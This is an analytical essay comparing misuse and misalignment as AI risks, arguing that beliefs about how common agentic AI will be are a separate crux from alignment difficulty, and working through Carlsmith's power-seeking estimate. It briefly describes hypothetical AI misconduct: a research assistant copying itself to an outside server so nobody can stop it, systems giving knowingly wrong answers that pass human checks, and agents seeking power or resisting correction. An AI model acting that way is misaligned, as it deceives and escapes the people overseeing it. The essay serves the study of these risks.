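# Expected AI agency as a source of disagreement about AI risk, separate from alignment difficulty

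## How people rank AI risks, and two beliefs behind the ranking

Advanced AI could cause serious harm in several ways, and people who study it disagree about which deserves the most attention. Some worry most that people will use AI systems as weapons, for instance to attack hospital computers or design a pathogen. Others worry most that the systems will pursue objectives nobody intended and that humans will lose control of them. A common explanation is that the two groups disagree about the technical difficulty of alignment, which means making an AI system do what its designers intend. According to this explanation, people worry more about loss of control than misuse if they think alignment is hard, and the reverse if they think it is easy.

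*Core views on AI safety* (2023), by the AI developer Anthropic, follows this pattern. It describes three scenarios that differ in how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. In the optimistic scenario, existing training methods are already largely sufficient, and Anthropic expected the main risks to come from problems such as deliberate misuse, widespread automation and shifts in international power. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than its makers, and Anthropic's job is to warn people of the danger.

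The explanation does not fit everyone, though. Two imaginary researchers, Ana and Ben, both think that an AI system that plans and acts for itself would be extremely hard to align. Ana ranks misalignment as the greatest danger. Ben ranks misuse first because he expects the powerful systems that people actually build to answer questions and draw up designs, and to leave the acting to humans, so he thinks the alignment problem will seldom come up. Anthropic briefly touched on his question in the same statement, writing that it remained to be determined whether future systems would act independently or merely generate information for humans.

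Writers on AI risk call a belief a "crux" if changing it would change a person's conclusion. For example, the weather is a crux for a picnic if a forecast of rain would make someone cancel it. *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, an attempt to set out the assumptions on which alignment researchers disagree, describes whether advanced AI will be an agent as a "strong crux" for one particular worry, a goal-directed superintelligence that resists correction.

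### Four sources of risk

In 2019, most analysts divided AI risk into misuse and accidents. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) added a third category, structure, for harms that involve neither misuse nor a malfunctioning system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) lists four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks.

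Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose using AI, such as a hacker using a system to attack critical infrastructure. Misalignment is harm from a system that pursues an objective its designers did not intend, such as an AI research assistant that copies itself to an outside server so that nobody can stop its experiment. Accidents, which Shah and colleagues call mistakes, can happen without bad intent from people or the AI. For example, a system running a power grid might lack the information that a line needs maintenance, overload it and cause a blackout. Structural risk comes from the situation that people and systems are in. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of nuclear deterrence. If AI made it easier to track missiles and submarines, a state might fear losing its ability to strike back and so feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, even if every machine had worked as designed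 and no government had wanted a war.

The border between misalignment and accident matters most for Ana and Ben, and writers draw it in different places. The older two-way division counted any harm from a system's unintended behaviour as an accident. Shah and colleagues call it misalignment if the system knew that it was acting against the developer's intent, and they take "know" very broadly. Their example is a system that gives confident answers which it knows to be wrong but which survive human checking. A machine that only answers questions could do that, so this kind of misalignment could occur even if Ben's forecast is right. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the foundation Open Philanthropy, defines misalignment by the system's objective instead. It likens misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving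 a bad presentation, because the behaviour is competent but serves the wrong objective. Misalignment in this narrower sense requires a system that has objectives, so this is the sense to which expectations about agency are directly relevant.

The categories of accident, misuse and structural risk overlap. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and early commentary blamed the car's vision system, which would make the death an accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking. They feared that an oversensitive system would make their car look bad beside its competitors, at a time when the chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Those career and market pressures are structural causes. Negligence is also hard to classify. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident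 vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter places negligent but unintended catastrophes somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah replies that calling something an "accident" need not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Some apparent disagreements about how to rank the risks will therefore be disagreements about how to classify them.

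### What a ranking measures

A person who says that misuse is "the bigger risk" may mean that it is more likely, that it would do more harm if it happened, or that its expected harm (likelihood multiplied by severity) is higher. These measures can produce opposite rankings. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone sees a 10 per cent chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people, and a 1 per cent chance of an AI takeover that kills all eight billion. Misuse is then ten times as likely, but misalignment has the higher expected deaths, at 80 million against 100,000. The chance of takeover would have to fall about a thousandfold, to one in 100,000, for misalignment to rank below misuse by expected deaths. A belief that agents will be uncommon can therefore easily change a ranking by likelihood, but it has to be held with great confidence to change a ranking by expected harm.

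Published rankings differ in this respect, and the difference is not always obvious. Shah and colleagues consider only harms large enough to hurt humanity significantly, and rank them by likelihood. They expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering already prevents most human mistakes of that size. They also set structural risks aside because an AI developer can do little about them alone, which does not mean they rank those risks low.

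*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) ranks risks on another basis, by how likely each would be to explain the outcome if the arrival of human-level AI had gone very badly. The candidates include catastrophic misuse, loss of control, a few people seizing power, and a global shift towards authoritarian states. The author's own guess is a "hot mess" in which many smaller failures add up, rather than any single one of these. This is closest to structural risk. This ranking doesn't measure how probable a bad outcome is, so its author and someone who fears misalignment most could agree on more than their lists suggest.

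### Agents, tools and goals

An agent is a system that uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of an objective. Carlsmith gives the example of a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. A thermostat is not an agent, because it reacts to the temperature without planning. Agency comes in degrees, and many systems fall between these two examples.

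A tool produces an output for a person to use and does not itself act to bring about an outcome. A printed map is a tool, and so is a program that finds the fastest route for a driver. Writing a plan is not enough to make a system an agent. On Carlsmith's account, a text generator that produces an excellent business plan on request has not thereby planned anything on its own behalf. He allows that a system that can only answer questions might be an agent if it chose its answers for their effects.

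Autonomy is how long and how freely a system acts without human approval, which is different from having goals of its own. A lorry driver who spends a week on the road without phoning the depot has a great deal of autonomy, but may have no goal that week except to deliver the freight. Delivering the freight is an assigned goal, meaning one that somebody gave the driver for a task. An agent's own goal is one it pursues whatever its instructions were, as when an employee spends the working day looking for another job. An agent may have only assigned goals. Carlsmith notes that a system can plan towards a task once it has one and have no continuing objective between tasks.

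*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* applies this distinction to the models of mid-2026. Its author argues that when a model given task X goes wrong, the failure is nearly always related to X. The model may satisfy the literal request but miss its point, or pursue X so eagerly that it breaks limits any user would have taken for granted. The author mostly does not see models pretending to do X while working towards an unrelated Z, even though models can make long plans. The author cites an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, with reasoning that filled 125 pages even in summary. The author concedes that scheming could emerge in more capable systems and is difficult to test for, so the observation is weaker evidence about future models than about present ones. Still, it gives an example of long planning without any visible goal of the model's own, so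 anyone who expects "agents" needs to say whether they expect long planning or independent goals.

Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make an agent do what its designers intend, given that someone builds the agent. Ana and Ben's case depends on that last condition. A shepherd may believe that a wolf is nearly impossible to train as a sheepdog and not worry about it, because farmers use dogs instead. How hard wolves are to train is a separate question from how many farms will have one.

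Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different goals give an agent reason to seek the same means. People who want to travel, raise a family or paint, for example, all have reason to earn money and stay alive. For AI, it implies that agents with very different objectives would have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The claim does not hold for every goal. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) contrast an open-ended goal such as maximising pleasure, for which more power would always be useful, with a closed-ended one such as having fun tonight. They expect strong incentives to push developers towards systems with open-ended goals.

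This claim is why people who fear misaligned agents tend to rank them high on severity. A reactor meltdown does immense damage, but as Carlsmith points out, the contamination is not trying to spread or to defeat the people cleaning it up. A capable agent with the wrong objective might well resist the people trying to correct it. Someone who doesn't expect AI systems to be agents lacks this reason for expecting the worst outcomes, however hard they think agents are to align.

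### Four combinations of the two beliefs

Ana and Ben hold two of the four possible combinations of beliefs about agents. The table shows how people with each combination tend to rank the risks.

| | Agents hard to align | Agents easy to align |
|---|---|---|
| **Powerful agents common** | Misalignment first (Ana) | Misuse and structural risk first, since agents faithfully serve bad users as well as good ones |
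| **Powerful agents rare or absent** | Misuse and structural risk first, with misalignment unlikely but severe (Ben) | Misuse and structural risk first, with misalignment last |

*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a post by a researcher at the organisation Convergence, uses a similar grid to discuss existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future. One axis is whether advanced AI will be agentic by default, and the other is whether it will seek power by default. The second question is close to alignment difficulty but not the same, because someone could think agents are hard to align and still expect their failures to be small and clumsy, with no attempt to gain power. Ana's place in the table therefore depends on a further assumption, that some of the failures would involve power-seeking. The post concludes that non-agentic threats such as misuse dominate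 where AI systems are neither agentic nor power-seeking.

The top right corner is more dangerous than it may look. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a would-be dictator needs an aligned system, because a misaligned one would not reliably carry out the plan. Successful alignment can therefore increase the danger from whoever gives the orders. They state that their argument assumes AI that pursues goals, so their dilemma between takeover and misuse falls entirely in the top row. Ben could accept the argument and still not expect the kind of AI it assumes.

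The Convergence post identifies a weak point in Ben's corner. If agents are rare but dangerous, a single reckless developer could still threaten catastrophe by building one superintelligent agent. Ben has to believe either that almost nobody will build one, or that other people's powerful tools could contain it. People within the same cell can also rank the risks differently because they hold different beliefs about misuse. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* predicts that AI will help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, but is less sure about biological weapons. Someone in Ben's corner who expected AI to favor defenders in both areas might rank structural risk above misuse.

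Misalignment ranks first in only one of the four cells. A person who ranks it highest probably believes both that agents will be common and that they will be hard to align, and giving up either belief would be enough to change the ranking. A person who ranks misuse highest could be in any of the other three cells, and the argument that would move them depends on which. Ben already thinks alignment is hard, so showing him that it is even harder would not change his ranking, but good evidence that companies were deploying powerful agents widely might. Someone in the top right cell already expects agents to be common and would instead have to be persuaded that alignment is hard. Someone in the bottom right would have to change their mind about both. It is therefore impossible to tell from the rankings alone whether people who disagree about AI risk disagree about the first belief, the second,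 or both.

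## How the two beliefs combine in an estimate of risk

A risk estimate with separate numbers for the belief about agents and the belief about alignment shows how much each contributes. Carlsmith made such an estimate in 2021, as a chain of six premises that together imply an existential catastrophe.

### Six premises and their credences

The chain concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which are advanced, make plans and are strategically aware. A system is advanced if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It plans in the relevant sense if it is an agent, and it is strategically aware if its model of the world covers the effects of gaining and keeping power over people. Such a system could predict, about as well as a human, what would happen if it tried to stop its operators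 from switching it off. AlphaGo, the program that defeated leading human players at the board game Go, plans its moves but is not strategically aware, because its model of the world covers only the board.

A group of simpler programs can also count as one APS system. Carlsmith imagines a company that replaces its chief executive with several programs. One predicts earnings, another proposes plans for which the first would predict high earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plan into tasks. None of the programs is trying to run the company, but together they plan and act as an agent would. Someone who expects businesses to run on many narrow tools might therefore be expecting APS systems without realising it.

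The table lists the six premises. Carlsmith gave each one a credence (a degree of belief written as a probability) that assumes the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Claim about the period up to 2070 | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
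| 3. Alignment | APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Damage | Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
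| 6. Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the final product to about 5 per cent and asks readers not to put much weight on the figure. When he used low and high estimates for each premise, the result ranged from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

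In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. The note gives no new credences for the separate premises, so it is unclear whether he had changed his mind about agents, about alignment or about the later steps. One clue is his reply to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI alignment. In Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith says he had been thinking of revising the disempowerment premise. He suspected that worlds with trillion-dollar failures and worlds in which humanity loses power altogether overlap more than his figures implied. Raising his credence in that premise alone from 40 to 78 per cent would bring the total to 10 per cent, so his estimate could have doubled without any change in his views on agency or alignment.

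Carlsmith also describes the product as a lower bound, because AI could take power even if one of the premises were false. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous agent out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive to do so. A system that did not meet the APS definition might also seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves misuse out of the estimate, so readers can compare his figure with a separate estimate for misuse.

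### Where beliefs about agency and alignment enter

A person's beliefs about agency affect the incentives premise. Carlsmith uses "incentives" in a broad sense. In his example, if people want to buy tables and flammable wood is the only cheap material, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would be just as happy with fire-resistant ones. Likewise, there can be incentives to build agents if agents are the cheapest way to get useful AI, or if planning arises in capable systems without anyone intending it. He puts most weight on a simpler reason, that agents would be useful.

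The premise is about incentives, not how common agents will be. Carlsmith expects AI systems that are not agents to play a key role in the economy in any case. The 20 per cent probability he gives to the premise being false mostly covers futures in which these systems do nearly all the work. A person could therefore agree that the premise is 80 per cent likely to be true and still expect a thousand tools for every agent, while someone who rejected the premise might still expect a few agents to exist.

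*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) words this step differently, as the claim that some AI systems will pursue goals consistently over long periods. It groups this claim with other preconditions, such as how soon capable systems will arrive, and treats misalignment as a separate step. Hadshar's condition is much easier to meet than Carlsmith's "strong incentives", since a single laboratory could meet it. Ben, who thinks agents would be very hard to align but expects few of them, could accept Hadshar's condition and reject Carlsmith's.

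Alignment difficulty enters the estimate through the third premise, which covers only one kind of misalignment, unintended power-seeking, and only in the situations that a system will actually meet after deployment. Carlsmith thinks it would be very difficult to build an APS system that would never seek power wrongly in any physically possible situation. He is much less sure how difficult it would be to build one that behaves well in practice, because its makers could limit its abilities, monitor it and choose where to use it. His 40 per cent probability for the premise reflects that uncertainty.

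The premise also compares aligned systems with misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy, so the credence someone gives it depends partly on how they expect developers to behave. A company that tests carefully and fears lawsuits would turn down a suspicious system that a company afraid of falling behind might accept. Soares suspects that much of his disagreement with Carlsmith over this premise comes from its wording about attractiveness, because he expects developers to feel forced to deploy systems whose faults are already visible. Two people could therefore agree about the technical problem and still give the premise different credences.

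The incentives premise and the alignment premise are connected in Carlsmith's own figures. In an appendix Carlsmith shortens the argument to three premises and drops the one about incentives. His credence in the alignment premise then falls from 40 to 35 per cent, because he thinks that fewer misaligned systems would look attractive if there were no strong incentive to build APS systems at all. These figures imply a third one. If x is his credence in the alignment premise when strong incentives are absent, then

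0.35 = (0.8 × 0.40) + (0.2 × x)

and x is 0.15. The inputs are round numbers, so 15 per cent is only a rough result, but it is far below 40 per cent.

Even when two things are connected in this way, the probability that both are true equals the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. But the connection makes the alignment question harder to answer properly. Ben has to suppose that he is wrong about agents, imagine a world in which companies badly want them, and judge how hard it would be to align them in that world.

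### How opposite beliefs produce the same ranking

Other people can put their own credences into the chain, as the reviewers did in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Suppose Ana, Ben and a third imaginary researcher, Carol, do this. Ana thinks agents will be both common and hard to align. Carol expects strong incentives to build agents but thinks they will be easy to align. All three accept Carlsmith's credences for feasibility, damage, disempowerment and catastrophe, which multiply to about 0.16 (0.65 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95). Each then multiplies 0.16 by their own credences for incentives and alignment difficulty.

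Suppose also that all three see a 3 per cent chance (an invented figure) of an existential catastrophe from misuse by 2070. Both figures refer to an existential catastrophe, so the two outcomes are roughly equally severe, and ranking them by likelihood should give the same order as ranking them by expected harm.

| | Incentives | Alignment | Misalignment catastrophe | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
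| Ana | 0.8 | 0.8 | 10.3% | Misalignment |
| Ben | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.3% | Misuse |
| Carol | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.3% | Misuse |

Ben and Carol reach the same estimate for opposite reasons, so survey researchers could not tell them apart even by asking for both their ranking and their estimated chance of an AI takeover.

Misalignment ranks first for anyone whose incentives credence (I) and alignment credence (A) satisfy

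I × A × 0.16 > 0.03

which means that the two credences must multiply to more than about 0.19. Ana's multiply to 0.64, Carlsmith's to 0.32, and Ben's and Carol's to 0.08. The threshold moves with the estimate for misuse. If that estimate were 1 per cent, the threshold would be about 0.06, and Ben and Carol would join Ana in ranking misalignment first.

The same arithmetic shows which belief is a crux for each person. If Ben became certain of the alignment premise, his estimate would rise only to 1.6 per cent, and he would still rank misuse first. His ranking would change if his incentives credence rose from 0.1 to above 0.23. Carol's ranking would change if her alignment credence rose to 0.24, but no evidence about incentives could change it by itself.

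Many people will differ from Ana on both beliefs, and the gap between their estimates and hers can be divided between the two. Dan's credence is 0.4 about incentives and 0.2 about alignment, so his estimate of the risk is also 1.3 per cent. His first credence is half of Ana's and his second is a quarter of hers, so his estimate is hers halved three times. One halving comes from his view of agents, which therefore accounts for a third of the gap, measured in ratios. His view of alignment accounts for the other two-thirds.

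The product is only a lower bound on the risk, which matters more for Ben than for Carlsmith because Ben thinks the incentives premise is probably false, and the product leaves out what could go wrong in that case. His credences imply a 58.5 per cent chance (0.65 × 0.9) that people could build APS systems but have no strong incentive to. His estimate of the risk from misalignment can rise by 1.7 percentage points before it equals his estimate for misuse. He can therefore rank misuse higher only if the chance of a takeover in such a world is below about 3 per cent (0.017 / 0.585 = 0.029). Low demand for agents might not keep the chance that low if one reckless developer could cause the catastrophe.

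### The effect of multiplying many premises

The example depends on multiplying six numbers, a method Soares objects to because people who want to appear reasonably uncertain avoid extreme probabilities and tend to give every step something near one half. Six steps at one half come to 1 in 64, or about 1.6 per cent, and three steps come to 12.5 per cent, whatever the argument is about. Carlsmith's 5 per cent lies between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the number of steps. He calls this mistake the multi-stage fallacy, and his example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who underestimated Donald Trump's chance of a presidential nomination by multiplying several stages. A candidate who survives the early stages probably has some strength that will help him in the later ones, so the later probabilities should rise.

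Carlsmith had tried to guard against such effects by restating the argument as a case for survival, which gives about a 95 per cent chance of survival. This did not reassure Soares, because that version lists ways humanity could escape, any one of which would be enough. Adding alternatives to such a list raises the total, just as adding conditions to a chain lowers it. He offered an opposing chain in which survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Credences of 50, 75 and 60 per cent in these conditions would leave a 22.5 per cent chance of survival.

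Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three of those things, and that arguments differ in how many separate events they require. A forecast that someone will win the lottery, then be struck by lightning during a shark attack, should get a tiny probability no matter how many steps one divides it into. He thinks the case for an AI catastrophe has at least two or three separate parts, including that advanced AI arrives and that people fail to control it.

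Carlsmith is right that a long chain of premises is not a mistake in itself, but Soares's worry is reasonable for the later premises. A world that has already suffered a trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking AI systems may well be unable to stop them. If the damage and disempowerment premises should both be 0.9, Ben's and Carol's estimates would rise to 4 per cent each, above the 3 per cent for misuse, and both would have to change their ranking. Their estimates would still be equal, for the same opposite reasons. The bias can therefore make a ranking wrong, but the two beliefs behind it remain distinct. It is also a reason not to compare a six-step estimate for misalignment with a single guess for misuse, since only the misalignment estimate comes from multiplying several probabilities.

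### Different meanings of "solving alignment"

Ben and Carol are harder to tell apart if "alignment" is defined very broadly, as getting the benefits of advanced AI safely by whatever design works. By this definition, a company that discovers a new drug with a system that only answers questions has succeeded at alignment. Ben expects such systems to be good enough for most purposes, so his forecast about agents becomes part of his belief about alignment, and he should agree with Carol that alignment is easy.

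In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith gives a narrower definition that separates the two. Solving the problem means building superintelligent agents, becoming able to use their main abilities safely, and getting the main benefits of superintelligent AI without losing control. People who get the benefits without building the agents have avoided the problem. In these terms, Ben expects people to avoid the problem and Carol expects them to solve it.

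*What is it to solve the alignment problem?* points out that avoiding the problem works only as long as nobody builds superintelligent agents. If somebody eventually does, people will have to find a way to handle them or lose control. People will have a method for building safe agents if Carol is right, but may not have one when they need it if Ben is right.

Mixing the two meanings leads to double counting. Suppose Ben sets his incentives credence at 0.1 because he expects safe question-answering systems to be good enough. If he then lowers his alignment credence from 0.8 to 0.3 for the same reason, he counts that reason twice, and his estimate falls from 1.3 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

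It also matters what counts as an agent. Soares discusses systems that defer to humans in some deep and lasting way, and suspects that Carlsmith might not class them as agents. Carlsmith replies that a perfect butler makes plans in pursuit of objectives and understands his situation, so a perfect AI butler would be an APS system that happened to be aligned. When he imagines a future without APS systems, he thinks of "sphexish" machines. The word comes from the Sphex wasp, known for repeating a fixed routine even when it no longer makes sense. Such a machine might do impressive work, but its planning would be too brittle or narrow for it to respond to an opportunity to gain power.

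A harder case falls between the butler and the wasp. Carlsmith describes a system whose only aim is to produce, in one attempt, a design that a second system will rate highly, and which has no goals for what happens afterwards. Soares answers that if developers could make a dangerously capable system keep to such a short-sighted aim, they would already have solved the hard part of alignment. A forecast that most AI will be short-sighted could therefore count as optimism about alignment or as doubt that AI will be agentic. By Carlsmith's definition it would usually be optimism about alignment, because an agent does not need long-term objectives. Another author could reasonably define agency differently. The two beliefs are separate as long as everyone in the discussion uses the same definition and counts each system only once.

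### Whether danger would discourage people from building agents

Ben might expect few agents because he thinks they are hard to align. Customers do not want a financial assistant that steals from them, and governments can ban products that cause disasters. Carlsmith mentions this as one reason developers might concentrate on other kinds of AI. He also expects serious failures to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements. Nuclear accidents helped to greatly reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and ethical objections have kept people from cloning humans.

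If this effect were strong, greater alignment difficulty could even reduce the risk. As an invented example, a person's incentives credence could equal 0.9 minus 0.8 times their alignment credence, with Carlsmith's other figures unchanged.

| Alignment credence | Incentives credence | Misalignment catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 3.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.6% |

Someone who was certain that aligned agents were much harder to build would rank misuse as the largest AI risk, because they would expect almost everyone to avoid agents. If they became slightly more optimistic about alignment, their estimate of the risk from misalignment would go up.

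The effect is probably weaker than this rule implies. People avoid a danger only if they notice it, and Carlsmith's alignment premise includes systems whose faults the decision-makers do not know about. Carlsmith also expects less responsible developers to use APS systems despite the risk, which would pressure the others to follow.

Historical evidence is mixed on whether visible failures lead to restraint. Soares argues that the coronavirus pandemic was a ten-trillion-dollar warning, and he predicted that governments would still not stop gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous. He notes that only a small number of academics defend that research, whereas AI has enormous business interests behind it. Carlsmith finds the example fairly compelling, but points out that the public reacted strongly to the much smaller disasters at Chernobyl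 and Three Mile Island. Visible failures would probably slow the use of AI agents in some places, but are unlikely to keep every capable developer away from them.

The multiplication can account for this effect, as long as the same caution isn't counted twice. Caution that keeps people from building agents in the first place lowers the incentives credence, and caution that follows an early failure lowers the credence in the damage premise. Carlsmith gives that premise 65 per cent, partly because he expects warnings before the worst failures and thinks people might act on them.

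It is more of a problem for explaining why Ben ranks the risks as he does. A useful test is to ask him whether he would still expect few agents if they were easy to align. If he says yes, perhaps because he thinks tools would do the same work more cheaply, his view of agency separately explains his ranking. If he says no, his ranking ultimately comes from his view of alignment, even though the low number appears under incentives.

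### One picture of intelligence behind both beliefs

The most serious doubt about separating the two beliefs is that both may follow from a single idea of what intelligence is. Soares holds that any AI capable of designing something that works in the real world must be directing its thinking towards outcomes, which he calls planning in pursuit of an objective. His example is a model trained to predict how proteins interact. The model could reduce its average error by learning how thousands of atoms move in the middle of an enzyme, when an engineer only needs to know whether a few atoms at the binding site react. Something has to focus the effort on the questions relevant to the goal. He compares asking for a working plan without this kind of thinking to asking for an accurate drawing of a maze from someone who has not observed it.

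Anyone who accepts this picture has reason to give high credences to both premises. On this picture, powerful AI will be agentic because being good at producing results involves pursuing them, and it will be hard to align because the ability to find whatever works includes the ability to find ways around human control. Soares accordingly gives the incentives premise 100 per cent, and he thinks that making a system defer to humans "all the way down" would take a mastery of its inner workings that nobody is close to. Someone who instead sees intelligence as a large collection of separate skills has reason to give both premises low credences. If nearly everybody held one of these two pictures, many people would be like Ana, many would doubt both premises, and few would be like Ben or Carol.

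A shared cause also makes it easier to get the arithmetic wrong. Suppose Erin thinks there is an even chance that intelligence is the pursuit of outcomes. If it is, her credence is 0.95 in the incentives premise and 0.9 in the alignment premise. If it isn't, her credences are 0.3 and 0.2. Her average credences are 0.63 and 0.55, which multiply to 0.34. The correct method is to multiply the credences within each case, which gives 0.86 and 0.06, and then average the products to get 0.46. With Carlsmith's other credences, multiplying the averages gives a 5.5 per cent chance of catastrophe, while the correct method gives 7.3 per cent. Multiplying the averages fails because learning that there were strong incentives to build agents would make Erin more confident that intelligence is the pursuit of outcomes, which should raise her credence in the alignment premise from 0.55 to 0.73. Carlsmith warns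 about this kind of error when he writes that people may find it difficult to imagine fully that the earlier premises are true.

Erin's estimate depends mainly on whether the picture of intelligence is right. It would be 13.7 per cent if she became sure that the picture was right, and 1 per cent if she became sure that it was wrong. It makes little sense to ask whether agency or alignment explains her ranking, because the same discovery would change her beliefs about both.

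The evidence may also link the two beliefs. Hadshar interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk from AI, none of them sceptics. One thought that the systems of the time were not goal-directed enough to show real power-seeking, so the argument depended on how goal-directed later systems became. Hadshar raises a similar uncertainty about goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it afterwards. Clear examples were scarce in 2023, which could be either because the problem is rare or because it appears only in more goal-directed systems. If it appears only in more goal-directed systems, a clear example of misalignment would also be evidence that AI systems were becoming agents.

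Carlsmith's position is the best reply to the idea that the two beliefs must be accepted or rejected together. He gives 80 per cent to incentives and only 40 per cent to alignment difficulty. In his replies to Soares, he is sympathetic to the claim that designing a working machine requires some kind of planning, but he doubts that such planning must extend to seeking power. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, uses sophisticated strategies that would not transfer to any other setting, and squirrels store nuts for the winter without doing whatever else might help them survive it. He also gives some weight to the possibility that AI systems will simply do what their developers train them to do. Someone can accept that useful AI will plan and still expect training to determine what it plans for, which is roughly what Carol believes.

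Ben's position is also coherent, but he has to reject more of Soares's picture than Carol does. He must think both that AI can do most valuable work without pursuing outcomes and that any system that did pursue them would be very hard to control. He can't base the second belief on Soares's argument about maze-drawing and proteins, because that argument contradicts the first. He needs another reason to think that agents are hard to align, such as the difficulty of checking what a trained system has learned.

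## What counts as an agent, and how goal-directedness is measured

In a forecast, "AI agents" can mean several things. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a collection of criteria from the research literature, groups forming, understanding and pursuing objectives under the heading of goal-directed behaviour. A system can have some of these abilities without the others.

Suppose an online shop tells a coding assistant to make its checkout page load faster. Overnight, the assistant times each part of the page, writes a plan, changes the code, runs the tests and puts the new version online. In the morning, an employee asks for a feature that will slow the page down again, and the assistant adds it. Whether the assistant is an agent depends on what someone means by "agent".

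| Question | The coding assistant | Does the argument for a misalignment catastrophe need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does it act without approval? | Yes, all night | It makes catastrophe easier, but a system could also mislead the people approving its actions |
| Does it plan over long periods? | Yes, for one night | Yes, since taking power from people would probably need many steps |
| Does it hold a goal across situations? | Only until the job ends | Yes, for as long as the plan takes |
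| Does it have goals nobody assigned? | Nothing it did suggests so | No, because an assigned goal can also lead to disaster |

Suppose the shop had told the assistant to keep profits as high as possible from then on. Instrumental convergence applies to assigned goals too, so a capable assistant could do great harm while pursuing what its owners had asked for. A goal of its own would add a different danger, because new instructions would not remove that goal and copies of the assistant working for other customers might share it.

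Persistence matters in both cases. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hot Mess of AI* that the usual misalignment scenario assumes a system that has the wrong objective and pursues it coherently over a long period. Ben, who expects powerful agents to be rare, therefore needs to expect few systems to plan and persist; expecting few to have goals of their own would not be enough.

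Time horizon, a common measure of AI progress, captures only part of goal-directedness. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, notes that this measure tracks agency through task performance without defining a goal. A long time horizon is evidence that a system can carry out long tasks, but not that it would keep pursuing anything after the task ends.

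### Prediction as the test of agency

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the intentional stance, which means treating something as an agent by predicting its behaviour from the goals and beliefs it would make sense for it to have. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises his view as saying that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it will do. For example, someone playing against a chess program could predict its next move from its code, but it is much quicker to assume that the program is trying to win and look for a good move. Assuming that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, however, does not improve on predictions based on gravity.

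This test requires neither looking inside the system nor knowing whether it has feelings. It also fits how people already talk about AI. *Math for AI safety* observes that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what the agent was trying to do.

The stance can help separate an agent's assigned goals from its own if the predictions cover enough different tasks. "It wants fast web pages" predicts everything the coding assistant did overnight but not what it did the next morning. "It does what the current user asks" predicts both. If the assistant had quietly left out the slow feature, and had done the same for other customers, assuming it had a goal of its own would start to look like the better way to predict its behavior.

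A goal can also fit behaviour by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, though nobody would say the rock is trying to stop the water. The paper uses this example against a formal version of Dennett's idea, in which a system is an agent if assuming an objective gives a shorter description of its behaviour. That version considers only what the system actually does, whereas Kenton and colleagues also consider what it would have done if the world had been different.

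### Agents as systems that adapt to consequences

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change how it acts if its actions affected the world differently. A company that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to reduce the flow of water through a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe became wider.

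Their small worked case has a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. Its chances of getting the cheese are

going right: (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70

going left: (0.75 × 0.1) + (0.25 × 0.9) = 0.30

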